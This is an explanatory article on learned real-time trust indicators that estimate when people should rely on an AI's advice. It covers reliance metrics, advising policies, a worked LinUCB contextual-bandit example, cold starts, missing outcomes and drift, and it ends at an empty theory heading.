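# Learned real-time indicators of when people should trust AI contributions

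## What a trust indicator does and which mistakes it should prevent

People now make many decisions after seeing an AI system's answer, such as a diagnosis or a suggested change to a program. The answer is usually right but sometimes wrong, so the person has to decide each time whether to accept it. A trust indicator is a learned model that estimates, before each decision, whether the person should rely on the AI's contribution.

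Suppose a dermatologist reads a written case and settles on one subtype of rosacea, but an AI answers with a different subtype and a supporting passage from a textbook. At least one of them is wrong. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, put 46 physicians in roughly this position. Each physician answered 16 dermatology questions alone, then saw a language-model assistant's answer and sources, judged whether the sources supported that answer, and could revise their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

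The average doesn't distinguish between two kinds of mistake, failing to adopt the AI's correct answer and giving up one's own. In 171 decisions, the physician was wrong at first and the AI was right, and physicians switched to the AI's answer in 110 of them. In another 48, the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong, and physicians kept their answer in 31. They therefore ended up with the correct answer in 141 of the 219 disagreements. Switching to the AI's answer every time would have given 171 correct answers.

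The physicians had citations to go on, but these made them more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was right. When a physician judged that at least one source supported the answer, adoption of correct advice rose from 34% to 77%, and resistance to wrong advice fell from 23 of 25 cases to 8 of 23. The groups were small and the citations weren't randomly assigned, so these effect sizes are rough.

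*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) describes a similar mismatch in teams that answered quiz questions with the help of two AIs. The features of an explanation that people trusted were not the ones that predicted a correct answer. Agreement between the AIs also swayed the teams. They switched answers 82% of the time when both AIs gave the same correct answer, and 45% when the AIs disagreed, even if one was right. When the AIs agreed on a wrong answer, teams abandoned correct answers more than 10% of the time, compared with 1.7% overall.

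An indicator would give the dermatologist an estimate of how likely the AI is to be right, fitted to past cases with known outcomes. It might use the type of question, the AI's confidence, the strength of the retrieved evidence and the dermatologist's initial answer to produce an estimate such as "in disagreements of this kind, the AI is right 35% of the time". A model may be able to weigh each cue by how well it has predicted correctness, which people evidently find hard.

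### Trust and reliance

The terms "misuse" and "disuse" come from research on autopilots and industrial controllers that predates today's AI. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley defined misuse as over-reliance on automation that leads to poor monitoring or biased decisions, and disuse as the neglect of automation that could have helped. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, gives examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit.

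Lee and See also distinguished trust from reliance, as most later work does. Trust is the attitude that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the situation is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is the observable behaviour of following the AI's contribution. Trust influences reliance but does not fully determine it. In an example from *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023), a client distrusts a bank adviser but still concludes that the advice is the best option available. In a 2026 pilot study, *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, clinicians reported less trust on average in wrong recommendations than in right ones, but still accepted half of the wrong ones. The name "trust indicator" is therefore slightly imprecise, because the aim is to improve reliance,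 and changing how people feel about the AI may or may not do that.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that measured this behaviour. It defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice, under-reliance as rejecting correct advice, and appropriate reliance as distinguishing correct advice from incorrect advice and acting on the difference. By that standard, a person who always follows a very accurate system does not rely on it appropriately, however good the results, because they never judge which advice is correct.

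Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it, is a well-known source of over-reliance. Human-factors researchers first described it in aviation. According to the 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the clearest experimental estimate for medicine comes from Dratsch and colleagues, who had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, so expertise offered only partial protection. The "AI" was simulated and its error rate was a design choice, so these figures do not carry over to a working clinic.

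People can also trust AI too little. The scoping review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* found over-reliance or a related bias in 10 of 57 studies, but it also found clinicians who dismissed alerts or lost trust sharply after seeing an error. A general warning to trust the AI less would help clinicians who over-rely on it but harm those who already trust it too little.

### Why one accuracy figure is not enough

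Lee and See use the term "temporal specificity" for how closely a person's trust follows moment-to-moment changes in what the automation can do, including changes that come with a new situation. A single accuracy figure can't help people adjust their trust in this way, because it is the same for easy and hard cases.

Schemmer and colleagues distinguish an AI's random errors, which follow no pattern that anyone could detect, from its systematic ones. If every error were random, the best strategy would be to always follow the AI if it is more accurate on average than the person, and never if it is less accurate. If some errors follow a pattern, a person (or a model) can judge case by case whether to trust the AI. The person and the AI may then achieve complementarity, meaning that together they do better than either does alone.

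An example makes this concrete. Suppose a person and an AI each answer 100 yes-or-no cases, and the person answers first.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Initial answer right** | 60 | 10 |
| **Initial answer wrong** | 20 | 10 |

The AI is right in 80 cases and the person in 70. There are only two possible answers, so they agree whenever both are wrong. They disagree in 30 cases, the 20 in which only the AI is right and the 10 in which only the person is.

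The advertised accuracy of 80% is misleading here because the person needs guidance only when they disagree with the AI, and in those 30 cases the AI is right 20 times, or 67%. Real data look similar. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets with over 41,000 human decisions on subjects from skin cancer to fake videos. The AI was right 77% of the time overall, but only about 62% of the time when it disagreed with the person.

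Even the corrected figure of 67% supports only the policy of always following the AI. That policy yields 80 right answers but gets all ten cases wrong in which the person was right. To get more than 80 right, someone has to know in which disagreements the person is right.

Suppose the person then sees the AI's answers and reconsiders. They adopt the AI's answer in 15 of the 20 cases where the AI is right and in 6 of the 10 where it is wrong, and change nothing when the two agree.

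| Measure | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Under-reliance rate | correct AI answers rejected ÷ disagreement cases where the AI is right | 5 ÷ 20 = 25% |
| Over-reliance rate | wrong AI answers adopted ÷ disagreement cases where the AI is wrong | 6 ÷ 10 = 60% |
| Switch rate | AI answers adopted ÷ all disagreement cases | 21 ÷ 30 = 70% |

The pair gets 60 + 15 + 4 = 79 answers right, nine more than the person alone and one fewer than the AI alone. Choosing correctly in every disagreement would have given 90, and the eleven reliance errors account for the full difference.

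The switch rate, which is the acceptance rate for advice that contradicts the person, is almost no help in measuring this. With the rate fixed at 21 of 30, someone who accepts all 20 correct answers and one wrong one finishes with 89, while someone who accepts 11 correct answers and all ten wrong ones finishes with 71, barely more than by working alone. Switching at random in 70% of disagreements would give 77 on average, only two fewer than the person in the example gets by judging each case. Overall agreement with the AI is no more informative, since it is 91% in all these versions.

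Published rates also need careful reading, because researchers use different denominators. Raees and Papangelis describe a "traditional view", taken by ten of their 22 studies, which counts any final answer that matches a wrong AI answer as over-reliance, even if the person had already made the same mistake unaided. In the example, this gives an over-reliance rate of 16 of 20, or 80%, and an under-reliance rate of 5 of 80, or about 6%. The formulas in Raees and Papangelis's appendix divide both kinds of error by all disagreements, which gives 20% and 17%. The same behaviour can therefore give an over-reliance rate of 80%, 60% or 20%, depending on the calculation.

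### A two-part measure of appropriate reliance

The rates of 25% and 60% follow the approach of Schemmer and colleagues, which ten of the 22 reviewed studies used. In this approach, a person answers, sees the AI's answer, then answers again. The researchers discard cases where the first answer matches the AI's and compute two proportions from the rest.

- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = cases in which a person who was wrong switches to the AI's correct answer ÷ all cases in which the person was wrong at first and the AI right.
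- Relative self-reliance (RSR) = cases in which a person who was right keeps that answer against wrong advice ÷ all cases in which the person was right at first and the AI wrong.

RAIR is one minus the under-reliance rate, and RSR is one minus the over-reliance rate. Both range from 0 to 1, and perfect discrimination gives a score of 1 on each. In the example, RAIR is 0.75 and RSR is 0.40.

The person's initial answer is essential because people can agree with an AI without being influenced by it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that nobody can infer reliance when the initial answer already matches the AI's. In a 2026 randomized simulation, *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians who saw a wrong AI suggestion gave the same wrong diagnosis in 56.9% of consultations. Physicians for whom the AI ran unseen in the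 background matched its wrong suggestion in 40.4%, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. Much of what looks like over-reliance in the first group may be mistakes the physicians would have made without seeing the AI's suggestion.

Schemmer and colleagues tried the measure on 199 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The AI was 86% accurate overall, but the researchers picked the reviews so that it was right on exactly half. One group saw only the AI's answer, and the other also saw the words that influenced it. RAIR was 29.6% without this explanation and 38.9% with it (p = 0.05), while RSR was about 70% in both groups.

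The paper interprets the first group's high RSR as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, which seems too generous. An RSR of 71.9% means that people adopted 28% of the wrong answers, and they adopted only 30% of the correct ones, so they were rejecting most advice whether or not it was right. Rejecting all advice would produce a high RSR, and accepting all of it would produce a high RAIR, so the two numbers have to be read together.

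Berger and colleagues use signal detection theory to split behaviour into discrimination (d′), the ability to tell correct from incorrect advice, and response bias (c), the general tendency to accept or refuse it. The formulas are d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½[z(H) + z(F)], where H is the share of correct advice adopted, F is the share of wrong advice adopted, and z converts a proportion into its position on the standard normal curve. A d′ of zero means no discrimination. A negative c means a tendency to accept advice, and a positive c means a tendency to refuse it. The pooled rates give the following approximate values.

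| | Correct advice adopted | Wrong advice adopted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100-case example | 75% | 60% | 0.42 | −0.46 |
| Berger and colleagues, ten datasets | 34% | 20% | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| Chanda and colleagues, physicians | 64% | 35% | 0.74 | 0.00 |
| Schemmer and colleagues, no explanation | 30% | 28% | 0.04 | 0.56 |
| Schemmer and colleagues, with explanation | 39% | 31% | 0.23 | 0.40 |

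The top row describes a person who accepts most advice and the second describes people who refuse most of it, yet they are about equally good at telling right advice from wrong. Their problems call for different remedies. A general bias can be corrected without a case-by-case model. In one of Berger's datasets, also on fake hotel reviews, the AI was 87% accurate and the people 51%, and taking more of its advice would have removed most of the problem. No general instruction can fix poor discrimination, because the person lacks information about the individual case, which a trust indicator is meant to provide.

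Schemmer and colleagues also propose counting reliance as appropriate if the person with advice is more accurate than both the person alone and the AI alone. The pair in the 100-case example fails this test, with 79 correct answers against 80 for the better of the two alone, and both groups in their experiment failed it too. The test is hard to pass when the AI is much more accurate than the person. It also treats both kinds of error as equally serious, which few doctors would do.

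All these measures assume that somebody knows the right answer, so they work best where an answer is plainly right or wrong. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), measured over-reliance was 15.6% under the original labels for 50 images. It fell to 7.8% when the researchers used an independent radiologist standard and kept only the 27 unambiguous images. An indicator trained on the original labels would have learned to warn against some correct advice. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) points out a further difficulty with language models, whose output can be partly correct or a matter of opinion.

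### Three uses of the estimate

A system can display an indicator's estimate, use it to show or withhold the AI's advice, or use it to choose whether the person or the AI makes the decision. The same estimate can lead to different results depending on which of these the system does. In the earlier example of 30 disagreements, an imperfect indicator might flag 12 as cases where the person should not follow the AI. Eight of those flags would be correct and four would be wrong.

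**Displaying the estimate** lets the person decide. The pair stays at 79 if the person ignores the display and reaches 84 if the person always follows it: the 60 shared successes, the eight correct flags, and the 16 unflagged cases in which the AI is right. A person who can also spot some of the indicator's mistakes could do better than 84. But the display is another cue, and people can rely too heavily on cues, as happened with the citations in the physician study.

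**Showing or withholding advice** changes what the person sees. The system hides the AI's answer in the 12 flagged cases, so the person's initial answer stands and they can't over-rely on the AI. It shows the answer in the other 18, where the person still has to judge it. If their old habits persist there, the pair gets about 81. A learned rule of this kind is an advising policy. Some advising policies choose among several forms of support rather than only showing or hiding advice.

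**Routing the decision** means the person never reacts to advice. The person decides the flagged cases and the AI decides the rest, so the result is 84 regardless of how the person tends to treat advice. But no person checks the AI's answers in the cases it decides. Berger and colleagues note that a human expert can be held accountable in a way an algorithm cannot, and that the European AI Act calls for human oversight in high-stakes uses.

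Routing does not require a learned model. Berger and colleagues tested a simple rule: the person and the AI answer independently, a shared answer stands, and a second person who has not seen the AI's answer breaks any tie. In simulations on the ten datasets, the rule was more accurate than ordinary AI advice on every one, by 4.45 percentage points overall. The tie-breakers sided with the AI in 71% of the disagreements where it was right, while people who received its advice directly adopted it in only 34%. When the AI was wrong, the tie-breakers sided against it less often (47% versus 80%), but those cases were less common. The rule needs no training data, but it does need a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. A learned indicator that is less accurate than the rule would be worth using only if it saved that labour.

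## How an indicator is built, trained and updated

The designer of an indicator first decides what it should estimate, because that determines what data it needs. The designer then chooses the features, the model to fit, and how high the estimate must be before the person should follow the AI.

### What to estimate

No dataset directly records whether someone should have relied on an AI, so a designer has to replace that question with one they can answer from past data. There are three main candidates.

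| Target | Question | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| **AI correctness** | Is the AI's answer right? | AI answers and outcomes |
| **Relative accuracy** | Is the AI more accurate than this person on this case? | AI answers, the person's unaided answers and outcomes |
| **Advice benefit** | Will this person decide better if shown the advice? | Final decisions made with and without advice, and outcomes |

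AI correctness is the easiest target to collect data for because it requires no records of human decisions. A hospital could run its AI on old scans with confirmed diagnoses and fit a model that predicts where it fails. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (2025) uses this target for software that detects bleeding in the brain. Hospitals can't inspect the internals of commercial radiology AI, so an ensemble of monitoring models rates confidence in each result from outside, without needing the new scan's true diagnosis.

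How much a person should trust an AI that is 60% likely to be right depends on whether that person is right 50% or 80% of the time. In *Who Should I Trust*, Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023) therefore estimated the accuracy of both the AI and the person. Each participant first predicted, without help, whether each of 20 people earned more than $50,000 a year. The system fitted a decision tree to those answers, and the participant could correct the resulting rules. To estimate the participant's accuracy on a new case, the system found the ten most similar cases with known answers, used the rules to predict how the participant would have answered them, and checked how many of the predicted answers were right.

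The person's estimated accuracy on a new case is an average over ten similar cases, with more similar cases counting for more. Each case contributes w × (1 if the person was right, 0 if wrong) + (1 − w) × 0.5, where w = 2 ÷ (2 + d) and d is its distance from the new case. If all ten cases lie at distance 2, each has a weight of 0.5, and someone who got eight of them right has an estimated accuracy of 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 65%. An AI with a calibrated confidence of 68% is then slightly more likely to be right, but a rule of trusting the AI only above 70% confidence would have favoured the person.

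Ma and colleagues tested this on 30 people, looking at cases where only the person or only the AI was right. Their comparison identified which of the two was right in 76.4% of these cases, against 66.7% for the 70% rule. In a small study by the same researchers, people's stated confidence was statistically unrelated to their accuracy, which is a reason not to use the simpler method of asking people how confident they are.

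Relative accuracy indicates whose answer is better, but not what will happen when the person sees the advice. They might ignore it, or it might confuse them. Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I stay or should I show?*, estimate the effect of showing it, which they call the value of information:

VoI(x) = r₀(x) − r₁(x)

Here x is the context, r₀ is the probability of a wrong decision without the support, and r₁ is the probability with it. A positive value means that showing the support helps.

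Training an indicator to estimate VoI can give quite different results from using uncertainty. In one dataset, people sorting emails into legitimate and fraudulent were right about 79% of the time alone and 76% with a model's predictions. Showing the predictions only for the most uncertain emails never beat showing none, however many emails were covered. A policy based on estimated VoI reached about 81% accuracy when allowed to show predictions for up to 30% of emails. Uncertainty indicates that a case is hard, but advice doesn't necessarily help people with hard cases.

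### Which targets need exploration

Once the outcome is known, anyone can work out whether the AI's advice and the person's initial answer were right, whichever the person followed. Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, call this full feedback. For example, doctors often start an antibiotic before the laboratory has tested whether the infection resists it, and the test later shows which choice would have been right. An indicator of AI correctness or relative accuracy can therefore learn from every such case. For relative accuracy, the system must record the person's answer before it shows the advice.

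Advice benefit can't be observed in a single decision, because each decision is made either with the advice or without it. Giacchetta and colleagues therefore have different people judge the same case under the two conditions. The comparison gives the average effect across the group, not the effect on a particular person. It also requires that, among similar cases, chance alone determines which ones come with advice. If a hospital shows advice only on its hardest scans, a simple comparison will make the advice look harmful.

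A system that learns advice benefit during use faces the same problem continually. If it always shows advice on clear images, it will never get data on whether people would do just as well without it. It therefore has to explore, which means occasionally trying the option that currently looks worse, and this will make some decisions worse. This is the reason to use a contextual bandit, an algorithm that chooses one of several options based on the context and receives only the reward of the option it chose.

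Bandits are also used where exploration isn't needed. In *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits* (Henrique and Santos, 2025), the bandit chooses an answer, and the indicator marks each party's opinion as trustworthy if it matches that answer. This indicator increased rewards by 10% to 38% on recorded decisions. But for a yes-or-no diagnosis, learning that "yes" was wrong also reveals that "no" was right, so an ordinary classifier updated after each case could learn the same thing without exploration.

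### What information to use

**Case features** let an indicator detect systematic errors. If an AI fails on blurry images and the indicator has no measure of blur, the indicator will treat those failures as random.

**AI confidence** is an obvious feature, but it often needs correcting first. Ma and colleagues used logistic regression, which tends to give calibrated probabilities. Neural networks usually need a further step that maps their raw scores to observed frequencies. *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024) says that many models' outputs provide no direct measure of uncertainty, and suggests also checking whether an image is so unlike the training data that the model probably can't handle it.

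**The initial answer** shows whether the person and the AI disagree, and it is useful in combination with AI confidence. Corvelo Benz and colleagues study the case, which they call alignment, where a positive outcome never becomes less likely as either the person or the AI grows more confident of it. Under alignment, the best rule sets a cut-off on AI confidence for each level of the person's confidence. With four levels for the person and 13 for the AI, an indicator has to learn four cut-offs instead of 52 verdicts.

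Real data satisfy this condition only approximately. Corvelo Benz and colleagues tried the shortcut on eight sets of recorded decisions, and it learned faster than the cell-by-cell approach in seven. The exception was an income-prediction task, where the chance of a positive outcome did not rise steadily with the AI's confidence.

The user's history includes their past accuracy on similar cases and how often they have accepted wrong advice. Behaviour during the case, such as how long the person spends on it, might also help. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (Noti and Chen, 2022) suggests adding signals of confidence or engagement in future. The only information its own policy uses about the user is their initial answer.

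An indicator can only use features that are available when it runs. Henrique and Santos use an "augmented context", which combines the case features with the person's opinion, the AI's opinion and the team's joint opinion. In their data on AI-assisted decisions, the joint opinion is the person's final answer after seeing the advice. An indicator that depends on that answer could still flag it as doubtful before anyone acts on it, but would run too late to help decide whether to show the advice.

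### Which model to fit

A **decision tree** sorts cases with a series of simple questions, such as whether the image is blurry and whether the AI's confidence is above 80%. Each branch ends with the share of similar past cases in which the AI was right. People can read a tree and correct it, which is why Ma and colleagues chose one to represent their participants. Seven of the ten people who tried to directly edit a tree said it didn't match how they made decisions, so the researchers turned the tree into a list of if-then rules.

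A **random forest** averages the predictions of many decision trees, each fitted to a different sample of the data. It is harder to interpret than a single tree but less sensitive to a few unusual cases. Noti and Chen trained one on 6,250 predictions that people made without help about criminal defendants, labelling each by whether the algorithm had been more accurate than the person. A **neural network** can learn more complicated combinations of features but generally needs more data.

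Advice benefit is harder to model because it is the difference between two error rates, and that difference may be small. Giacchetta and colleagues break each error rate down by the true answer. They estimate how likely each answer is to be true, then how often people err when that answer is true, with and without the advice.

Suppose that people working alone miss 40% of fraudulent emails and wrongly flag 10% of legitimate ones, and that with advice both figures are 20%. For an email with a 30% chance of being fraudulent, the error rates are:

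- alone: 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 19%
- with advice: 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 20%

The system should withhold the advice. But if the chance of fraud is 60%, people are wrong 28% of the time alone and 20% of the time with advice, so the system should show it. A simpler approach is to fit one model to all the decisions, with the presence of advice as a feature. On the real emails, this blurred the difference between deciding alone and deciding with advice so much that the model predicted a benefit from advice in almost every case and never withheld it.

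A contextual bandit is a procedure for choosing options and learning from the results. It needs a model to make its estimates, so it is not an alternative to these models. Henrique and Santos tried bandits built on linear models, trees and neural networks, and a different one performed best on each of their three datasets.

Bandits also don't account for the effect of one choice on later cases, such as when people learn from the advice or stop thinking for themselves because of it. Reinforcement learning can, because it optimises a whole sequence of choices. *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses it to learn policies for two goals, accurate decisions and improvement in the person's own skill. For the second goal, a policy might show an explanation without the answer.

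### When to follow the AI

To turn an estimate into a verdict, someone must decide how bad each kind of error is. Suppose a person and the AI disagree on a question with two possible answers, so that exactly one of them is right. Let p be the probability that the AI is right, c_over how bad it is to follow the AI when it is wrong, and c_under how bad it is to reject the AI when it is right.

- Following the AI has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_over.
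- Rejecting it has an expected cost of p × c_under.

Following is cheaper when

p > c_over ÷ (c_over + c_under)

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If following a wrong AI is three times as bad as rejecting a right one, it is 75%. In the earlier example of 100 cases, the AI was right in 67% of disagreements, so the person should follow it under the 50% threshold. Under the 75% threshold, they should keep their own answer unless an indicator can identify cases where the AI's chance of being right is above 75%. Corvelo Benz and colleagues derive a more general threshold, in which each combination of decision and outcome has its own value.

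The rule changes when there are more than two possible answers, because both parties may be wrong. The person should then follow the AI if P(AI right) × c_under is greater than P(person right) × c_over. Suppose the AI has a 40% chance of being right about a difficult skin condition and the physician has a 20% chance. If c_under and c_over are equal, the physician should prefer the AI's answer even though it is probably wrong, and should also consider getting another opinion. An indicator that displayed only "the AI is probably wrong here" would be accurate but push the physician towards the answer less likely to be right. This is a strong reason to estimate relative accuracy rather than AI correctness alone.

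How well the threshold works also depends on calibration. If an indicator reports 80% for cases in which the AI is right 65% of the time, it will wrongly signal that people should trust the AI whenever the threshold is between 65% and 80%.

Noti and Chen's policy gives advice when its score exceeds 0.42. They based this threshold on frequency rather than cost, choosing it so that the policy would advise about as often as the algorithm was more accurate than the person in the training data. For advice benefit, Giacchetta and colleagues prove that the best policy shows support wherever VoI is positive. If the system may show support in only a limited share of cases, it should pick those with the highest VoI. They also prove that a policy based on estimated VoI can do worse than never showing support, but by at most an amount that depends on the estimation error.

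### LinUCB, step by step

LinUCB (linear upper confidence bound) is a widely used contextual bandit. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010) developed it in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* to choose stories for the Yahoo front page. An advising policy can use it to decide whether to show advice, with a reward of 1 if the person's final decision is right and 0 if it is wrong.

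The context x is a list of numbers. For each option, the algorithm keeps a matrix A, which records the contexts in which it has tried the option, and a vector b, which records the rewards.

1. Start with A as the identity matrix (ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere) and b as all zeros.
2. For a new case, compute θ = A⁻¹b for each option. The estimated reward is θᵀx.
3. Add a bonus of α√(xᵀA⁻¹x), which is larger for options the algorithm has rarely tried in similar contexts.
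4. Choose the option with the highest total and observe the reward r.
5. For that option only, add xxᵀ to A and r × x to b.

The bonus makes the algorithm explore. The algorithm can choose an option because its estimated reward is high or because the estimate rests on little data. In the second case, trying the option provides information and shrinks the bonus.

Suppose the context records only whether an image is clear, x = (1, 0), or blurry, x = (0, 1). No image is both, so A is diagonal and can be inverted by taking the reciprocal of each diagonal entry. For each type of image, the diagonal entry in A is one plus the number of times the algorithm has tried the option, and the entry in b is the number of right decisions. With α = 0.5, the scores after 20 cases might be as follows.

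| Image and option | Right decisions | A | b | Estimate (b ÷ A) | Bonus (0.5 ÷ √A) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, show | 7 of 8 | 9 | 7 | 0.778 | 0.167 | **0.94** |
| Clear, withhold | 3 of 4 | 5 | 3 | 0.600 | 0.224 | 0.82 |
| Blurry, show | 1 of 3 | 4 | 1 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.50 |
| Blurry, withhold | 3 of 5 | 6 | 3 | 0.500 | 0.204 | **0.70** |

The algorithm will show advice on the next clear image and withhold it on the next blurry one. The estimates are lower than the raw success rates (for example, 0.778 instead of 7 ÷ 8 = 0.875) because the identity matrix has the same effect as adding one case with a reward of zero. This keeps the algorithm from treating one or two early successes as proof.

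Suppose the next image is clear, the system shows the advice, and the person decides wrongly. For showing advice on clear images, A rises from 9 to 10 and b stays at 7. The estimate falls to 0.700, the bonus to 0.158 and the score to 0.86. That is still above the 0.82 for withholding advice, so the system will show advice on the next clear image too. If that decision is also wrong, the score drops to 0.79 and the system switches to withholding. By then people have been right in 7 of 10 clear cases with advice and 3 of 4 without it. This evidence is far from conclusive, but the switch will produce more data on withholding, which has been tried less often.

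The choice of α matters a great deal with so few cases. Li and colleagues give the formula α = 1 + √(ln(2/δ) ÷ 2). Under certain assumptions, the true expected reward then lies within the bonus of the estimate with probability at least 1 − δ. For 95% confidence, α is about 2.36. With that value and the figures in the table, clear images would score 1.56 for showing the advice and 1.65 for withholding it, so the system would withhold it only because it had tried withholding less often. Li and colleagues say the formula may be too cautious in practice, and they tuned α on a separate day of data.

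An implementation of LinUCB for a trust indicator should use the original formulas, because the version that Henrique and Santos print leaves out the identity matrix and α, and computes θ from the latest reward instead of the accumulated total. Without the identity matrix, the matrix A has no inverse until the algorithm has seen enough different contexts.

### Training in advance or during use

An indicator trained in advance is ready from the first case, and its developers can test it before anyone depends on it. The drawback is that its training data come from other people or other conditions. In *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies*, Bhatt, Chen and colleagues (2023) argue that it is unrealistic to expect records of a new user's past decisions under every form of support the system could offer. Their tool, Modiste, therefore starts with no information about the user and learns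 from each decision.

Training an indicator in advance also makes it hard to account for how people react to the indicator itself. When Noti and Chen showed advice at random, participants who received it less often were more likely to accept it. Data from a system that always shows advice may therefore understate how much advice influences people when it is shown selectively. The finding also conflicts with an assumption Giacchetta and colleagues need to estimate VoI, that a person's response depends only on what they see in the current case. People may also draw conclusions from the absence of advice. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) points out that a real system might withhold advice because the model is uncertain, the task is hard, the advice has little predicted value, or the user has certain characteristics. The user can't easily tell which of these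 reasons applies.

Learning during use avoids some of these problems but creates a **cold start**, a period when the indicator has too little data to be useful. At first, LinUCB gives every option in the example an estimate of zero and a bonus of 0.5, so its first choice is arbitrary. Modiste likewise starts with an estimated error rate of 50% for every form of support.

This period can be long. Estimating a rate near 50% to within ten percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes roughly 100 cases. Two options and two types of image make four combinations, which would require about 400 cases from the same person, and a realistic context has far more than two values. An algorithm can make useful choices before its estimates are that precise, but an indicator that learns from one person alone has to keep its context very simple.

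The usual solution is to combine the two approaches. Li and colleagues describe a "warm start", in which a model trained on earlier data supplies the initial estimates and new data adjust them. They also describe a hybrid version of LinUCB, in which some coefficients are shared by all options and others are specific to each, so that estimates for a new option can draw on data from existing ones. An indicator could similarly combine a shared estimate of how blur affects the AI with an adjustment for each user. Henrique and Santos recommend using earlier or simulated data to choose the model before deployment, since none of their models was best everywhere.

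### Late and missing outcomes

An indicator can learn only from cases whose outcomes it receives. Henrique and Santos assume that the outcome arrives immediately and is accurate, but acknowledge that in practice it may be late, noisy or unavailable. A delay mostly slows learning, as long as the system stores the context, the AI's answer and the initial answer until the outcome arrives. It can also temporarily bias the indicator if some kinds of outcome arrive sooner than others.

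Missing outcomes are a more serious problem when the decision determines whether anyone sees the outcome. A bank finds out whether a borrower defaults only if it grants the loan. If an AI wrongly recommends refusing a loan and the loan officer agrees, the bank will never see evidence of the mistake. An indicator trained on the visible outcomes will learn about over-reliance that led to bad loans, but not over-reliance that led to unfair refusals. Noti and Chen's data have a similar gap because they cover only defendants whom judges released.

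*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decided whether arrested people had to pay cash bail or could go free on a signed promise to return to court. A risk-assessment tool produced a recommendation in every case, but the judge saw it in only a randomly chosen half.

The judge and the tool disagreed in 284 of the 943 cases where the judge didn't see the tool's recommendation. In 195 of these, the judge chose the signed promise and the tool recommended cash bail, so the person's later conduct showed who was right. In the other 89, the judge required cash bail and the tool recommended the promise. Nobody knows how those people would have behaved without cash bail, so nearly a third of the disagreements have no usable label.

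Even so, the researchers could estimate the effect of showing the recommendation. Because it was shown to the judge at random, the cases with and without it were alike on average, and the unknown outcomes cancel when the two groups are compared. The researchers can therefore learn a rule for when to show it. A rule for when to follow the tool is harder to learn because it depends directly on the missing outcomes. They can only calculate a best and a worst case, so their rule is to follow the tool only where it would do better than the judge even in the worst case.

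### Drift and new versions of the AI

An indicator's estimates go out of date when the cases, the AI or the user changes. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) tested a model that was trained on Telegram data from January and never retrained. Its error rate rose from 13% that month to 35% by May. The paper also tested a monitor that measured the model's uncertainty without using outcomes. This measure rose only from 0.21 to 0.24, and it was slightly lower in May than in March although errors had continued to increase. Such a monitor may give an early warning, but working out how much to lower an indicator's estimates requires fresh outcomes.

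Replacing the AI with a new version can suddenly change its performance. *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* warns that an update may improve performance for some patients or findings and reduce it for others. The indicator's advice could therefore become wrong for a particular group even if the new version is more accurate overall. The paper recommends that manufacturers decide before approval how they will handle such mixed results and what counts as a substantial change.

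Standard LinUCB adapts slowly because it gives old and new cases equal weight. Suppose an option has earned a reward in 90 of 100 cases of some type, and after an update it earns one only 40% of the time. Its estimated reward starts at 90 ÷ 101 = 89% and takes about 395 more cases to fall to 50%. One remedy is to give older cases less weight. If each new case reduces the weight of all earlier ones by 1%, the algorithm relies mainly on the last hundred or so. The estimates then adjust faster after a change but are noisier when nothing has changed.

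A better remedy for indicators of AI correctness and relative accuracy is to retrain them before the new version of the AI is released. If the developers have kept past cases with their outcomes and the users' initial answers, they can run the new version on those cases and retrain on the results, without asking anyone to make new decisions. This doesn't work for advice benefit, because nobody has yet seen how people respond to the new version's advice, so the system has to explore again.

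Users also change how they decide. In Noti and Chen's experiment, people who worked without advice predicted zero risk for a defendant 10.5% of the time, and these predictions were more accurate than their average prediction. People who always saw the algorithm's estimate, which was never zero, almost stopped predicting zero, even in the answers they gave before seeing the advice for each case. An indicator trained on the original answers would no longer match how people decide, so its developers need to keep collecting initial answers after release.

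## Theory: how much an indicator can gain

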